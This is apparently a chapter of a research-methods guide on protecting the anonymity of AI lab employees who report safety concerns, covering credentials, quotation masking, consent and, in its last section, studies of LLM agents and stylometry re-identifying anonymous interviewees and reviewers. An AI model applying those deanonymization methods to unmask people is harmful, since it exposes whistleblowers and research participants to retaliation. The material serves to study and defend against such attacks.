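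The protection depends on how many people hold a certificate. If only eight of the 40 ask for one, the issuer knows that every answer must come from one of those eight. The issuer should therefore give certificates to everybody, or at least to many people who have no plan to answer. Participants should also wait before using theirs, since the issuer and the organiser could otherwise match a certificate issued at 3:00 with an answer sent at 3:05.

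Someone who obtains two certificates can still answer twice, so the issuer has to keep a record of who already has one. In the design described in *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018), a person could also answer twice if the issuer replaced the group's cryptographic key during the survey, so the survey has to close before the key changes. A certificate also can't prove that the person answering currently works at the lab. An employee can lend their phone to a friend, and one who leaves the lab can keep answering as current staff until the certificate expires.

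Researchers can also combine credentials with randomised response. In *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (2022), a participant's device randomises a fact in the certificate and proves that it did so correctly, so participants cannot skip the randomisation and give the safe answer. This works only for facts the issuer has certified. An issuer might certify someone's length of service, but it does not know whether they have held back a safety concern.

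Another kind of group signature could help with documents. *Crypto-Book* (2014) describes an addition to SecureDrop, a system through which journalists receive files from anonymous sources. The source signs a document as one member of a listed group, and the journalist can verify that someone in the group signed it without learning who. Listing 18 evaluators instead of 5,000 employees would make the signature more convincing, but would also make it easier for the company to identify the source.

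### Psst and proof from a work account

Labs are unlikely to issue certificates for surveys about their own failings, so it helps if staff can prove their employment from accounts they already have. Psst, a non-profit that helps whistleblowers come forward together, worked on this in 2025 with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab. Nora Trapp describes three prototypes that don't need a central authority to issue an identity.

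One method uses the company's own network. Large organisations have well-known blocks of network addresses, so a server can detect that a visitor is connecting from inside one. The company would normally see the visit too, so the prototype routes the connection through a service that carries traffic for many websites, which makes it look like a visit to an ordinary site. Psst can then certify, with a signed token, that an anonymous user was recently inside the company's network. Trapp concedes that visitors and other non-employees may use the same network, and that small organisations often have no address block of their own. The method also relies on people connecting from work, where the employer may monitor the device itself, whereas AIWI advises participants to avoid work devices and insecure networks. One employee could probably also collect several tokens, which is a problem for surveys.

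Another prototype uses the fact that sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub have already verified many people's work email addresses. A browser extension records what the site sends to the user and produces a proof that the site has confirmed an address at the company, without revealing the user's name or full address. Nothing new passes through the employer's mail system. Former employees can also use it if they verified their address before leaving. This is useful for a history of safety decisions but is a source of error in a survey of current staff.

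The last prototype uses email signatures. *KeyForge* (2019) explains that under DKIM, a standard designed to stop spam and forged messages, a mail server signs the contents of each outgoing email along with details such as the sender's identity. A signature is therefore good evidence that an email came from the company, but not that the person presenting it wrote it, since anyone who has received an email from an employee has a signed copy. The Harvard tool deals with this by generating a random grocery list, which the employee emails from their work account to their personal one. They then upload the email, and the server checks the signature and returns a credential.

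In that version the participant hands over the email, which normally contains their address, and has to trust the server to delete it. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this by keeping the email on the participant's device. The device would prove that it holds a message with a valid signature from the company's domain and that the message contains the agreed list. The organiser would learn only the part of the address after the @ sign. A signed email is lasting evidence because, as *KeyForge* points out, anyone who steals it can prove who sent it. A server that kept the uploads would therefore hold verifiable proof of who took part.

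Blocking duplicates is harder here than with a certificate. A tag based on the email message stops someone from using that message twice, but they can send themselves another. A tag based on their email address prevents this too, but staff addresses are easy to guess, so the tag must be made with a secret key, ideally one held by an organisation that never sees the answers.

A proof of this kind hides the participant's address from the researcher, but it does not hide the email from the employer. The message goes through the company's mail server, which may log the sender, recipient, time and text. Even an email containing only a grocery list might look suspicious if several safety researchers send themselves one in the week a survey opens. At a start-up with six employees, the domain alone narrows the participant to six people. At a large company the domain reveals little about who the participant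 is, but it can also be too broad to be useful. A Google address does not show that someone works for Google DeepMind, let alone on safety.

Psst also aims to protect the first person to report a problem. In the protocol that Trapp describes, a report stays encrypted, in fragments on several independent servers, until somebody else reports the same kind of problem at the same company. The servers then release the fragments to the intended recipient. Survey researchers could use the same idea so that even they cannot read any answers from a lab until ten people there have responded. That would be a stronger promise than not publishing answers below the threshold. It would also make duplicates more dangerous, because one person with ten credentials could unlock the answers of a colleague who relied on the threshold for protection.

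The Harvard team also explored processors with a sealed area that even the server's owner cannot inspect. A participant's device can check which program is running there before it sends anything. Staff could then confirm that a survey runs its published code, but they would have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Trapp notes that some manufacturers have a history of vulnerabilities.

### Choosing a check

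| Method | What the organiser learns | For how long | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open link with plausibility checks | Answers, timings and the link used | As long as it keeps the data | Well-informed impostors get in and cautious staff get removed |
| Work email or document, then deletion | Name and employer | Hours or days, if deletion covers every copy | Forgotten copies, repeat answers |
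| Random codes from a separate checker | Answers; only the checker sees names | Until the checker destroys the list | The two compare records, or staff pass codes on |
| Anonymous credential | That a certificate holder answered once | The organiser never has the name | Too few holders, lent certificates |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a work email | The employer's domain | The organiser never has the name | Mail logs, small employers, repeat answers |
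| Token from the company network | Employer and network address | Until it deletes its connection logs | Visitors, monitored devices, repeat answers |

For a single survey of 40 people, random codes are probably the best choice, because participants can understand them without knowing any cryptography. Someone outside the research team checks that each person works at the lab, ticks them off a staff list, and lets them draw a sealed single-use code from a pile without seeing the code. The researcher receives the answers with valid codes but never sees the list. As with certificates, the checker should offer a code to all 40. Because the researcher doesn't know who gave which answers, they can't send reminders only to people who haven't answered, or ask anyone to explain a puzzling reply.

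An interviewer already knows who the participant is, so they can check employment directly. They can ask to see a staff badge during an unrecorded video call and note only that they confirmed the person's employment. A badge number, exact job title or screenshot would add nothing to the evidence and could identify the participant to anyone who later obtained the notes.

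## Quoting and describing interviewees

Researchers can calculate how much a survey table reveals, but they have no formula for a page of interview quotations. The UK Statistics Authority's *Ethical considerations associated with Qualitative Research methods* advises researchers to use their judgement about how much detail to include. *Qualitative Data*, a guidance page for people who check research results before release, says that almost no guidelines exist for this kind of material. It lists a few suggestions from the US Census Bureau, such as removing names, locations, dates and proper nouns. At a frontier lab, these steps would stop most strangers from identifying a participant, but a colleague who witnessed the events described would still recognise the story.

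### Deductive disclosure

Deductive disclosure happens when readers identify a participant from the person's traits or circumstances. Interview studies often cite a 2009 article on it by the health researcher Karen Kaiser, though Joan Sieber was already using the term in 1992, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Author's Commentary on "Keeping Things Private"*. In Sieber's example, a researcher names a school district, and someone who knows the district identifies a teacher by age, gender and years of service.

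Indirect identifiers are harder to track in an interview study than in a table because they are scattered across the description of the speaker, the quotation and the researcher's commentary. For *Welcoming is not a verb, it’s a methodology* (2026), a study of organisations that serve migrants in South Africa, the researchers checked whether participant codes, job details, employers and quotations could identify someone when combined. They then described roles and experience in broader terms.

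### Outsiders and insiders

In *Internal Confidentiality*, Tolich (2004) distinguished external confidentiality, which protects participants from people outside the research, from internal confidentiality, which protects them from each other. Internal confidentiality fails when one participant recognises what another told the researcher in private. At a lab, colleagues who never gave an interview know as much about an interviewee as those who did, so the researcher should treat everyone who works there as an insider.

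*Anonymising interview data* (Saunders, Kitzinger and Kitzinger, 2015) describes interviews with more than 50 people from a similarly close-knit group, all of whom had a relative in a vegetative or minimally conscious state. The UK has few such patients, and some of the families had met in rehabilitation units, charities or support groups. Some participants belonged to the same family and did not want their relatives to recognise parts of what they had said. The expected readers included the field's leading doctors and lawyers, who could have identified a family from a single word that a patient had called out.

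It is harder to protect interviewees from being identified by insiders than by outsiders, because a researcher can search public pages for matching details but cannot check what colleagues remember. *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them* (2026), a literature review, points out that an insider may recognize someone from a phrase that means nothing to the researcher. Insiders also have more reason than the public to try to identify an interviewee. For example, a manager who rushed a test will want to know who told the researcher about it.

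### Pseudonyms, job titles and participant numbers

A pseudonym does little more than remove a direct identifier. Saunders and colleagues used invented names because they found bare descriptions, such as a gender and an age range, impersonal and harder to follow through a story. But *‘It’s All Public Anyway’* (2023), an article about research with parents of children who need a lot of support, points out that a name may suggest a gender, age, culture or religion. If a team has only one woman, calling her "Anna" identifies her to colleagues, while calling her "Tom" protects her but misleads readers about who felt able to challenge a manager. A neutral label avoids both problems, but readers then cannot tell whether women and men had different experiences.

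Broader job titles protect people with unusual roles. Saunders and colleagues changed "theatre director" to "job in the Arts", but they kept the occupation of a beauty therapist who looked after her unconscious daughter's nails. When a nurse cut one nail too short and it bled, the mother was so upset that she began to discuss how her daughter might be allowed to die. Her job explains why the injury affected her so much. At a lab, changing "head of biological testing" to "research scientist" could hide one person among hundreds, but readers would no longer know whether the speaker had run a disputed test or only heard about it.

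Researchers can also describe the sample as a whole instead of each participant. *Expatriate Nurses’ Experiences of Psychological Safety and Cultural Adaptation* (2026), a study of 17 foreign nurses in Saudi hospitals, gives nationality, hospital, speciality and length of service only as totals. Where a nurse's own words named a country, the researchers kept it but attached no other such detail to that nurse. When an event has been in the news, even totals may reveal too much. *The experiences of dealing with consequences of an avalanche*, an interview study of soldiers who had survived a disaster, restricts what it reports about the group because the media had covered the disaster.

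Dropping participant numbers limits the damage if a reader recognises one quotation. *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)* raises the risk of such recognition as a concern for its interviews in the small research system of Flanders.

### Splitting one person's quotations

Dropping participant numbers leaves readers unsure whether two quotations come from the same person. Splitting goes further by giving one person's quotations different pseudonyms, so that readers think they come from different people. An insider who recognises one of the quotations then does not automatically learn who said the rest. Saunders and colleagues call splitting a "smoke screen". They used it when participants had insulting nicknames for doctors, or admitted to smuggling pets into a hospital or reading medical notes without permission. One woman suggested it herself before describing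 how her husband had controlled her life until his injury.

Saunders and colleagues concede that splitting can mislead readers. If one of eight lab employees appears under two names, readers will count nine people, and two complaints from the same person will look like independent reports. The researcher should therefore explain in the methods section that some participants have more than one pseudonym, and should use the original transcripts to count how many people reported a problem.

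### Paraphrase, composites and altered details

If a participant has also spoken in public, a reader could search for a quoted phrase and find the same words in a news interview, as Saunders, Kitzinger and Kitzinger (2015) warn in *Participant Anonymity in the Internet Age*. Paraphrasing removes the searchable wording and makes the person's writing or speaking style harder to recognise. However, the events remain as recognisable as before, and readers have to trust the researcher's interpretation. For example, "They told us to move on" and "they shut us up" could both become "managers ended the discussion", although the second is a more serious accusation.

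A composite character combines several people's accounts into one. Saunders and colleagues avoided composites and used only words that participants had spoken. In a study of AI lab staff, a composite could create false evidence. If one engineer objected to a test and another lost a promotion for unrelated reasons, a composite of the two would look like a victim of retaliation. Composites can also harm participants, because a colleague who recognises one anecdote may assume that the same person holds all of the character's other opinions.

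Altering a detail means replacing it with a false one that preserves the point. Saunders and colleagues invent an example in which a mother cannot bear to have her unconscious daughter's feeding tube withdrawn because the daughter once had anorexia. They might change the anorexia to cancer of the oesophagus, which also makes eating difficult, and, if that was not enough, change the daughter to a son. Alteration doesn't work when the meaning depends on the detail. One mother felt that the spirit of her injured son had merged with that of his identical twin, and changing "twin" to "brother" would have made the passage meaningless.

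When disguising interviewees at a lab, false details are riskier than vague ones. A researcher who changes a meeting's date from March to May may not realise that the lab launched a model in April, and that the change makes a rushed test before the launch look like a late one after it. Attributing a quote to someone on another team directs suspicion at that team's members, who may never have spoken to a researcher. It is usually better to write "one spring" or "a safety team" than to invent a month or a team.

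Masking also tends to hide minorities, because unusual people are the easiest to recognise. Saunders and colleagues usually did not say when a relationship was gay, and regretted that this hid the variety of the families. A lab study that leaves out visa status for the same reason could fail to show that employees whose right to stay in the country depends on their job find it hardest to object.

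Saunders and colleagues spent more than a month's labour on a first pass at masking 20 interviews, and ran out of money before they had masked everything they had permission to share. They checked each quotation again before publication.

### Delaying publication and leaving the lab unnamed

Delaying publication can reduce the harm if someone is identified, since by then a participant may have left the lab or earned their equity, but it also makes the evidence older. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and quoted many of them by name. He noted that he usually wrote up interviews one to four months later, and in one case a year later, so the experts' opinions might have changed. A lab can also dismiss an old criticism of its testing by pointing to a newer procedure, and readers may find it hard to tell whether the problem persists.

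Waiting to publish can make a quotation easier to trace. Some families in the brain injury study went to court after their interviews, and court transcripts can contain details, such as a patient's job, that seemed harmless when the researchers left them in. Lab employees may similarly resign in public or testify between the interview and publication. The researcher should therefore search for new public statements shortly before publishing.

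Leaving the lab unnamed makes interviewees harder for outsiders to identify, because they have to consider staff at several companies instead of one. It gives much less protection from insiders, who will recognise an incident from their own workplace. As with the Gladstone report, it also means that no lab has to respond to the criticism and that readers find it harder to verify. Saunders and colleagues cite critics who argue that concealing where events happened cuts them off from their history and can leave those in power unchallenged.

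Researchers can limit the loss by keeping the facts about the setting that affect the argument. Saunders and colleagues removed the names of hospitals but still distinguished England and Wales from Ireland, because law and health policy differ between them. For a separate paper about care settings, they planned to link comments about the same place while removing or changing the speakers' pseudonyms. A lab study could likewise compare named labs in one chapter and quote unnamed employees of unnamed labs in another, provided the two chapters do not describe the same incidents.

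### One quotation in three versions

Suppose that an employee of the example lab says this in an interview, and the researcher prints it word for word:

> "The Thursday before launch, our director said we had two days for the bio test, not ten. I'd run that test at my last lab, and I told him two days gets you a coin flip with a certificate. He said we'd patch it later. I was the only one who objected in writing." (P7, evaluation team)

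A second version mixes paraphrase with a few of the original words:

> A safety staff member recalled that a manager cut the time for a safety test to a fifth shortly before a launch. The participant objected that the result would be unreliable. The manager replied that "we'd patch it later".

The third is shorter and vaguer:

> One participant described a manager shortening a safety test before a launch, although staff had objected.

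| Identifying element | What it tells an insider | Evidence lost without it | Gone from version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P7" | Which other quotations are this person's | Whether several complaints have one origin | 2 |
| "evaluation team" | The speaker is one of 12 people | That testing models is the speaker's job | 2 |
| "The Thursday before launch" | Which meeting, and so who attended | A date to compare with the lab's published tests | 2 |
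| "our director" | Whom the speaker works for | How senior the decision-maker was | 2 |
| "the bio test" | Who works on that test | How serious a missed danger could be | 2 |
| "at my last lab" | A career that a staff profile may show | The speaker's experience of the test | 2 |
| "a coin flip with a certificate" | A phrase colleagues may have heard before | How little the speaker trusted the result | 2 |
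| "objected in writing" | Who sent a message that the company can find | That the lab had a written warning | 2 |
| "two days … not ten" | Which test, for those who remember the schedule | The size of the cut | 3 |
| "I told him" | The speaker was one of those who objected | That the account is first-hand | 3 |
| "we'd patch it later" | The manager may remember saying it, and to whom | The manager's reason | 3 |

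Suppose six team members attended the meeting, two of them objected aloud, and one of those two also wrote a message. Anyone who knows about the message can identify the speaker from the first version. From the second version, a colleague who attended and remembers the cut can only narrow the speaker down to two people. But the other person who objected knows they weren't interviewed, so they can still identify the speaker.

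The third version is much safer if it could describe more than one event. Suppose managers at the lab shortened tests before three launches, and 15 of the safety staff attended at least one of the meetings where they did so. One of those 15 trying to identify the participant would have 14 candidates. But readers can't tell from this version whether the manager cut the test by a day or by most of its length, or whether the participant saw it happen.

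The researcher can recover some of this evidence by reporting it separately from the speaker. If three participants described shortened tests, the researcher could state once, for all three accounts together, that the largest cut left a fifth of the planned time. Colleagues from that meeting would then know that someone had described the cut, but not whether that person was one of the two who had objected. Before choosing a version, the researcher should ask the participant who else objected and who knows about the written message.

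### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) used several of these techniques with participants from frontier labs in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four others used to, nine came from universities, three from other companies and two from non-profits.

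Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching the research literature, eight through conference workshops, and the other ten through professional contacts and referrals. They asked early participants to suggest people who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with them. Referrals tend to produce like-minded participants, and asking for people who disagree works against this.

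The participant table gives each person a number, a type of employer and a general role. It lists all eleven current and former lab researchers as "Research Scientist" and doesn't name their labs. Field and colleagues counted five companies as frontier labs, so the table alone leaves a very large anonymity set. Readers can see that lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research while academics more often named obstacles, but they can't compare one lab with another. For example, when one lab researcher praises leaders for talking openly about the risks, readers don't learn which lab's leaders these are.

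Some quotation labels give more detail about the participant than the table does. Because each participant keeps the same number throughout, a reader can connect that detail to everything else the person said. The participants may have agreed to this. To avoid revealing extra detail by accident, a researcher can write one label for each participant and have somebody check every quotation against it, including those in appendices.

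Before asking any questions, Field and colleagues read out a consent script and recorded each participant saying "I confirm". They promised to transcribe the recording within 48 hours, anonymise the transcript and delete the recording unless the participant wished otherwise. Until then, participants could change their answers or withdraw. They could also skip questions and review their quotations before publication.

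The 48-hour limit means that researchers need not keep recordings and names together for long. But a participant who remembers on the third day that only two people knew about an incident is too late to withdraw. The later review partly makes up for this, because participants can see which words the researchers want to use. However, the researchers can send people their quotations only if they still know who said what, so they must keep a link to names until the review, even if they promise to anonymise transcripts within two days.

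Field and colleagues recorded the interviews on Google Meet and transcribed them with a private copy of OpenAI's Whisper or with the commercial service Otter.AI. The first author read the transcripts and developed the themes alone. Field and colleagues then used Anthropic's Claude to classify each participant's views for the study's charts, for example on whether labs would keep their best research models to themselves. Claude received one anonymised transcript at a time, along with the participant's number and type of employer, and returned a category with supporting quotations.

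Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made some of the tools used in a study whose participants included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nothing suggests that any company looked at the interviews, and a private copy of Whisper can run without sending anything to OpenAI. Still, a Google DeepMind employee may not want to criticise managers on a Google video call. Even with the names removed, a transcript still contains the participant's story, which staff at an AI provider that stores the text could recognise. For a study of misconduct, it would be safer to let participants choose how to talk and to run the transcription and analysis on the researchers' own computers.

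Field and colleagues asked about a less sensitive subject, mostly forecasts and opinions on policy, which many lab researchers also give in public. Even so, only about one in seven of those invited took part. People may have declined because they were busy or not interested, so the figure does not show how many were afraid to talk.

### Consent given once or in stages

Participants usually consent before the interview, when they don't yet know what they will say. *An alternative approach to deductive disclosure* (2010) describes Kaiser's proposal for a second consent form after the interview. Participants can let the researcher use everything, including their name; use everything except their name, with a warning that readers may still identify them; or use the interview only after masking or removing whatever they specify.

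Participants can also choose different levels of detail for different audiences. In Kaiser's example, a support group member lets a journal article include details that the report to the group omits. This works only if the group doesn't read the journal. Lab staff will read a public report about their own lab, so a participant who wants to hide something from colleagues has to keep it out of every public version, but might still allow the full account in a confidential briefing for a regulator.

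An incident in the brain injury study shows why it helps to discuss anonymity a second time. One man whose story had already been in the media accepted that readers might recognise him. During the interview, he described taking rubber gloves into his relative's care home, intending to kill the relative. When the interviewer raised anonymity again, he quickly agreed to a separate pseudonym for that passage. He would not have told a journalist about this plan, and nothing in his earlier consent suggested that he would want this protection.

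*‘It’s All Public Anyway’* tried Kaiser's approach with 27 parents. The parents received both forms in advance and could take a few days after the interview to think about the second, which was optional. They could ask for a transcript and change their minds until the study ended. The researcher found the process valuable but did not compare it with ordinary consent, and heard parents' opinions of it only when some happened to offer them.

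In a study of lab staff, staged consent should cover each quotation together with its label and the sentences around it, since a harmless quotation can identify someone when it appears next to certain descriptions. The participant may be the only person who knows which words could identify them. Saunders and colleagues sent one woman her transcript so that she could delete anything her family might recognise, and concluded that nobody else could have done this. Each participant should see only their own material, because a full draft would show them what the others had said.

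| | Consent given once | Approval of each quotation and label |
|---|---|---|
| What the participant knows when deciding | The topic and the planned protection | The exact words and description |
| Who looks for identifying details | The researcher | The researcher and the participant |
| How long the researcher must keep contact details | Until the interview, or a short withdrawal period ends | Until shortly before publication |
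| Main risk to the participant | A detail that only insiders recognise | Messages that show they took part |
| Main risk to the evidence | Guarded answers from the start | Late withdrawal of the strongest quotations |

Kaiser did not expect many people to withdraw material, and pointed to studies in which participants wanted to share more than researchers had assumed. Those findings may not apply to employees who could lose their jobs. A researcher can limit the effect of withdrawals on the study by agreeing in advance that participants may remove identifying details or whole quotations but may not rewrite the conclusions. The researcher should also report how many quotations participants withdrew.

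Some participants will not want to hear from the researcher again. One participant in the brain injury study, whose relative had died, was trying to move on. The end of the interview is a good time to ask whether participants want to review their quotations and how to contact them safely, and to agree on what happens if they don't reply. In that case, the safest default is to use the vaguest version of the quotation that still supports the finding.

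### Recruitment through a manager

None of these techniques hides a participant from a gatekeeper, the person who gives a researcher access to an organisation, if the gatekeeper knows who took part. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) reports interviews with 21 people at a large Danish software company, which it calls SoftHouse. The director of the company's AI programme recruited them by approaching project managers and passing on the invitation, and volunteers contacted her directly. She also gave an interview.

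Alami and colleagues promised participants anonymity from their own organisation as well as from readers. They did not give the company any interview data or tell it who had taken part or declined. They also removed the names of systems, business units and partners from quotations. But they acknowledge that the director knew the participants, and she ran the programme whose effects on staff they were studying.

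Their participant table lists each person's gender, role, years at the company, years in the industry and the AI tools they used. This is of little use to an outsider. But somebody who knows the names of all 21 participants starts with an anonymity set of 21 instead of the company's 1,200 employees, and needs only 4.4 bits of information to single out one of them. Each row gives several details that a colleague is likely to know, and the participant number links the row to the quotations. Totals for the whole sample, as in the study of nurses, would have given the director much less information for identifying participants.

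The study reports no harm to anyone, and some participants spoke frankly. One thought colleagues were using AI out of fear, because the company was measuring their progress with it. Alami and colleagues found little evidence that staff opposed the adoption of AI itself, but the strongest opponents may have been unwilling to volunteer to the person in charge of adoption. Twelve participants later discussed a report of the findings and generally recognised their own experience in it. This checked the researchers' interpretation, but could not show what people who had not taken part would have said.

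In a very small company, the researcher may also be an insider. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) examines how a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles dealt with the EU's AI law. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer and chose the participants with its chief technology officer. An outside researcher helped run the workshop and served as an independent observer, but this could not conceal the participants' identities from management. The arrangement suited a workshop on meeting legal requirements, but would not suit a study of whether staff trust the governance officer.

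Even when a researcher needs a lab's permission, the lab should not learn who takes part. The lab can send the same invitation to all 40 safety staff, with replies going to an address that only the researcher can read. Interviews should take place outside the office.

If the lab insists on choosing the participants, the researcher cannot promise them anonymity within the company and must tell them before the interview which managers know they are taking part. Some will then decline or keep to safe subjects. The published study should state who chose the participants, so that readers do not take an absence of complaints as evidence that the lab has no problems.

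## Re-identification by AI agents and by writing style

A manager who chose a study's participants already knows who they are. Anyone else used to need hours of searching and some knowledge of the field to identify an interviewee, and few would have bothered. An AI agent with web search can now do the same work in minutes, for a few dollars or less. Some language models can recognise an author from a single text without searching.

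### From a transcript to a name

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) divides re-identification into four steps. The model first lists clues from the text, such as a job, a city or a past project. It then searches the web, or a prepared collection of profiles, for people who fit several of the clues. Next it compares the most likely candidates with the text, looking for matches and contradictions. Finally it rates its confidence, and gives no name if the rating is too low.

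AI agents can re-identify people from weak clues. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents two of a person's film ratings, with the scores and dates blurred, and asked them to find that person's history among the anonymous rating histories of 1,000 people. OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right history 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a method that specialists had designed for this task.

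When AI agents try to identify an interviewee on the open web, the hardest step is finding the person's name. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested agents on 822 synthetic interview transcripts, which a model had written from public facts about real people. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the agents identified them 91% of the time, but the best agent's searches turned up the name for only 53% of the transcripts. Cutting off web access does not remove the risk, because three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) named 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

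Participants gave nearly half of the personal details in these transcripts when answering the first question, which asked about their working day. Deleting that answer therefore removes many of the clues, but the rest are scattered through the conversation.

### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 transcripts of interviews in which its Claude model asked professionals how they used AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. The 125 scientists interviewed each described a recent research project from first idea to final result. Tianshi Li linked six of the scientists' interviews to specific publications in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026).

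Li first had a model read all 125 transcripts and mark those that discussed published work, such as a paper or a dissertation, which left 24. An agent with web search then looked for publications that fitted each project, rated every candidate from "very low" to "very high" confidence, and gave reasons for and against it. Li repeated the search until no new "very high" matches appeared, then compared all seven with the transcripts by hand. In six cases the methods, results, timeline and team all fitted. The seventh project had probably not been published yet, although the agent had found related papers by many of the same authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

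The six matches are a quarter of the 24 scientists Li selected for mentioning publications, but 5% of all 125 scientists. A match to a publication does not always identify the speaker. A paper with five authors leaves an anonymity set of five, though some of the six matches were to dissertations, which have only one author.

Other researchers have since tried to identify participants from the same interviews. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. They matched 43 participants (3.4%), with a higher rate among scientists than in the other groups. No participant has confirmed any of these matches, so all three results rest on the researchers'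 judgement.

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the transcripts and asking participants for consent again. Li says the company replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified this in the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. According to Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, a spokesperson also said that participants knew their answers would be public, and that Anthropic follows rigorous procedures in research where people expect anonymity.

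Consent to publication is a real defence, but it does not show that participants expected readers to find their names. The interviewer had told those in the general workforce group that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them. Some of the scientists criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills. Li also noticed that several had added details in reply to follow-up questions until the project was easy to recognise. A curious human interviewer at a lab can draw out identifying details in the same way.

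### Precision and recall

Researchers use two measures to describe how well an agent identifies people. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the agent names correctly, which indicates how likely a participant is to be found. Precision is the share of the agent's guesses that are correct, which indicates how far a reader can trust a name it gives. An agent that answers only when nearly certain will have high precision and low recall.

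Calculating either requires knowing the right answers, so Lermen and colleagues used people whose identities or accounts they could already connect. Some were users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then tested whether a model could restore the connection. In other experiments, they split one person's Reddit comments into two artificial accounts and tried to match them.

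| Task | Candidates | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Hacker News users by searching the web | Open web | 90% | 67% |
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 99% | 45% |
| Match one person's film comments in different Reddit communities | 9,781 | 99% | 3% |
| Match one person's older and newer Reddit comments | 10,000 | 99% | About 33% |

An adaptation of the best-known older method had a recall of only 0.1% in the LinkedIn task. A larger pool of candidates gave people surprisingly little protection from the newer method. At 90% precision, its recall was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000. The amount people had revealed made more difference. In the film task, also at 90% precision, recall was 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

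People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page may be easier to match than people who are trying to stay anonymous. They have no reason to conceal their employer or city when they post, and those clues remain after researchers remove the link. The test on split Reddit accounts has a similar weakness, since someone with a secret second account may write differently there. Lermen and colleagues accept that their measured recall may be too high for people who are hiding, but argue that an agent is unlikely to make more wrong guesses about them.

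Even if that is right, precision would fall. In the web search task, the agent gave 226 correct names and 25 wrong ones. If careful people were only a quarter as likely to be identified and the agent still gave 25 wrong names, it would give about 57 correct ones, a precision of about 70%.

Precision also depends on whether the right person is among the candidates at all. Let π be the share of texts whose author is in the pool. For those texts, the agent names the right person at a rate *T* and a wrong one at a rate *W*. When the author is not in the pool, it names somebody anyway at a rate *F*. Then

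Precision = π*T* / [π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*]

Suppose *T* is 50%, and *W* and *F* are both 5%. Half of the names the agent gives will be right if only one author in ten is in the pool, compared with 91% if every author is. A manager who reads a study of their own lab is in the second situation, because they have a staff list and know that the participant is on it, while a stranger who finds an anonymous post may not know where to look for its author.

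### Writing style

Stylometry identifies authors by their writing habits, such as how often they use common words like "which", how they build sentences and where they put commas. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) distinguishes between attribution (searching for other texts by the same author) and verification (deciding whether two texts share an author).

Stylometry is designed to disregard topic, because two engineers who write about the same test will use many of the same words. An agent that matches facts relies on topic and can ignore style. Researchers can therefore paraphrase to help hide a participant's style, but to guard against fact matching they need to delete details or make them vaguer.

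Stylometry may work less well when comparing different kinds of text, such as a research paper and a conversation. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier tests usually covered one kind of text, a few languages or a narrow range of lengths, which makes it hard to tell how well the methods work on other texts.

The newest language models combine style and content to identify authors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without web search, writing samples or a list of candidates. One test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor who wrote them had ever been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. On a sample of 2,000, giving the model the conference's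 public list of 3,672 reviewers raised this to 76%. The maximum possible was 84%, because some reviewers were not on the list.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to style. In another test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to name an author of each of 34 new papers. It succeeded for 12% of them with only topic keywords, 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% with the full text. The full text contains more of the author's style, but also more of their ideas and references. Among public reviews in various fields, Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not.

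Identification depended most on the model's prior familiarity with the writer. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer's name. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated as unknown and 76% of those by people it rated as very familiar. On Reddit, it identified 2% of comments by users who had not posted in the community during the past year and 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts there.

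The journalist Kelsey Piper describes a similar experience in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper from 125 words of an unpublished draft, but it could not name friends who had published little. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed two other members of the group. Piper suspects that people pick up their friends' habits of wording. These are anecdotes, but if the same thing happens in a lab, the model may name a participant's teammate who never spoke to the researcher. Piper also found that the model often gave nonsensical reasons for its correct guesses. A manager might find such reasons convincing even when the guess is wrong.

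### What this means for lab staff

None of these experiments used interviews with frontier lab staff, so applying their results to labs requires inference. The ICML reviewers are probably the closest comparison. Many lab researchers publish papers, review for the same conferences and post often on social media, so models are likely to be able to recognize their writing and their work. In the synthetic interviews, agents confidently and correctly named professors 51% of the time on average and actors 6%. Wen and Li attribute the gap to professors' public records of employers, research areas and publications. A well-known lab researcher presumably has a similar public record, but a colleague in security or operations may have published nothing.

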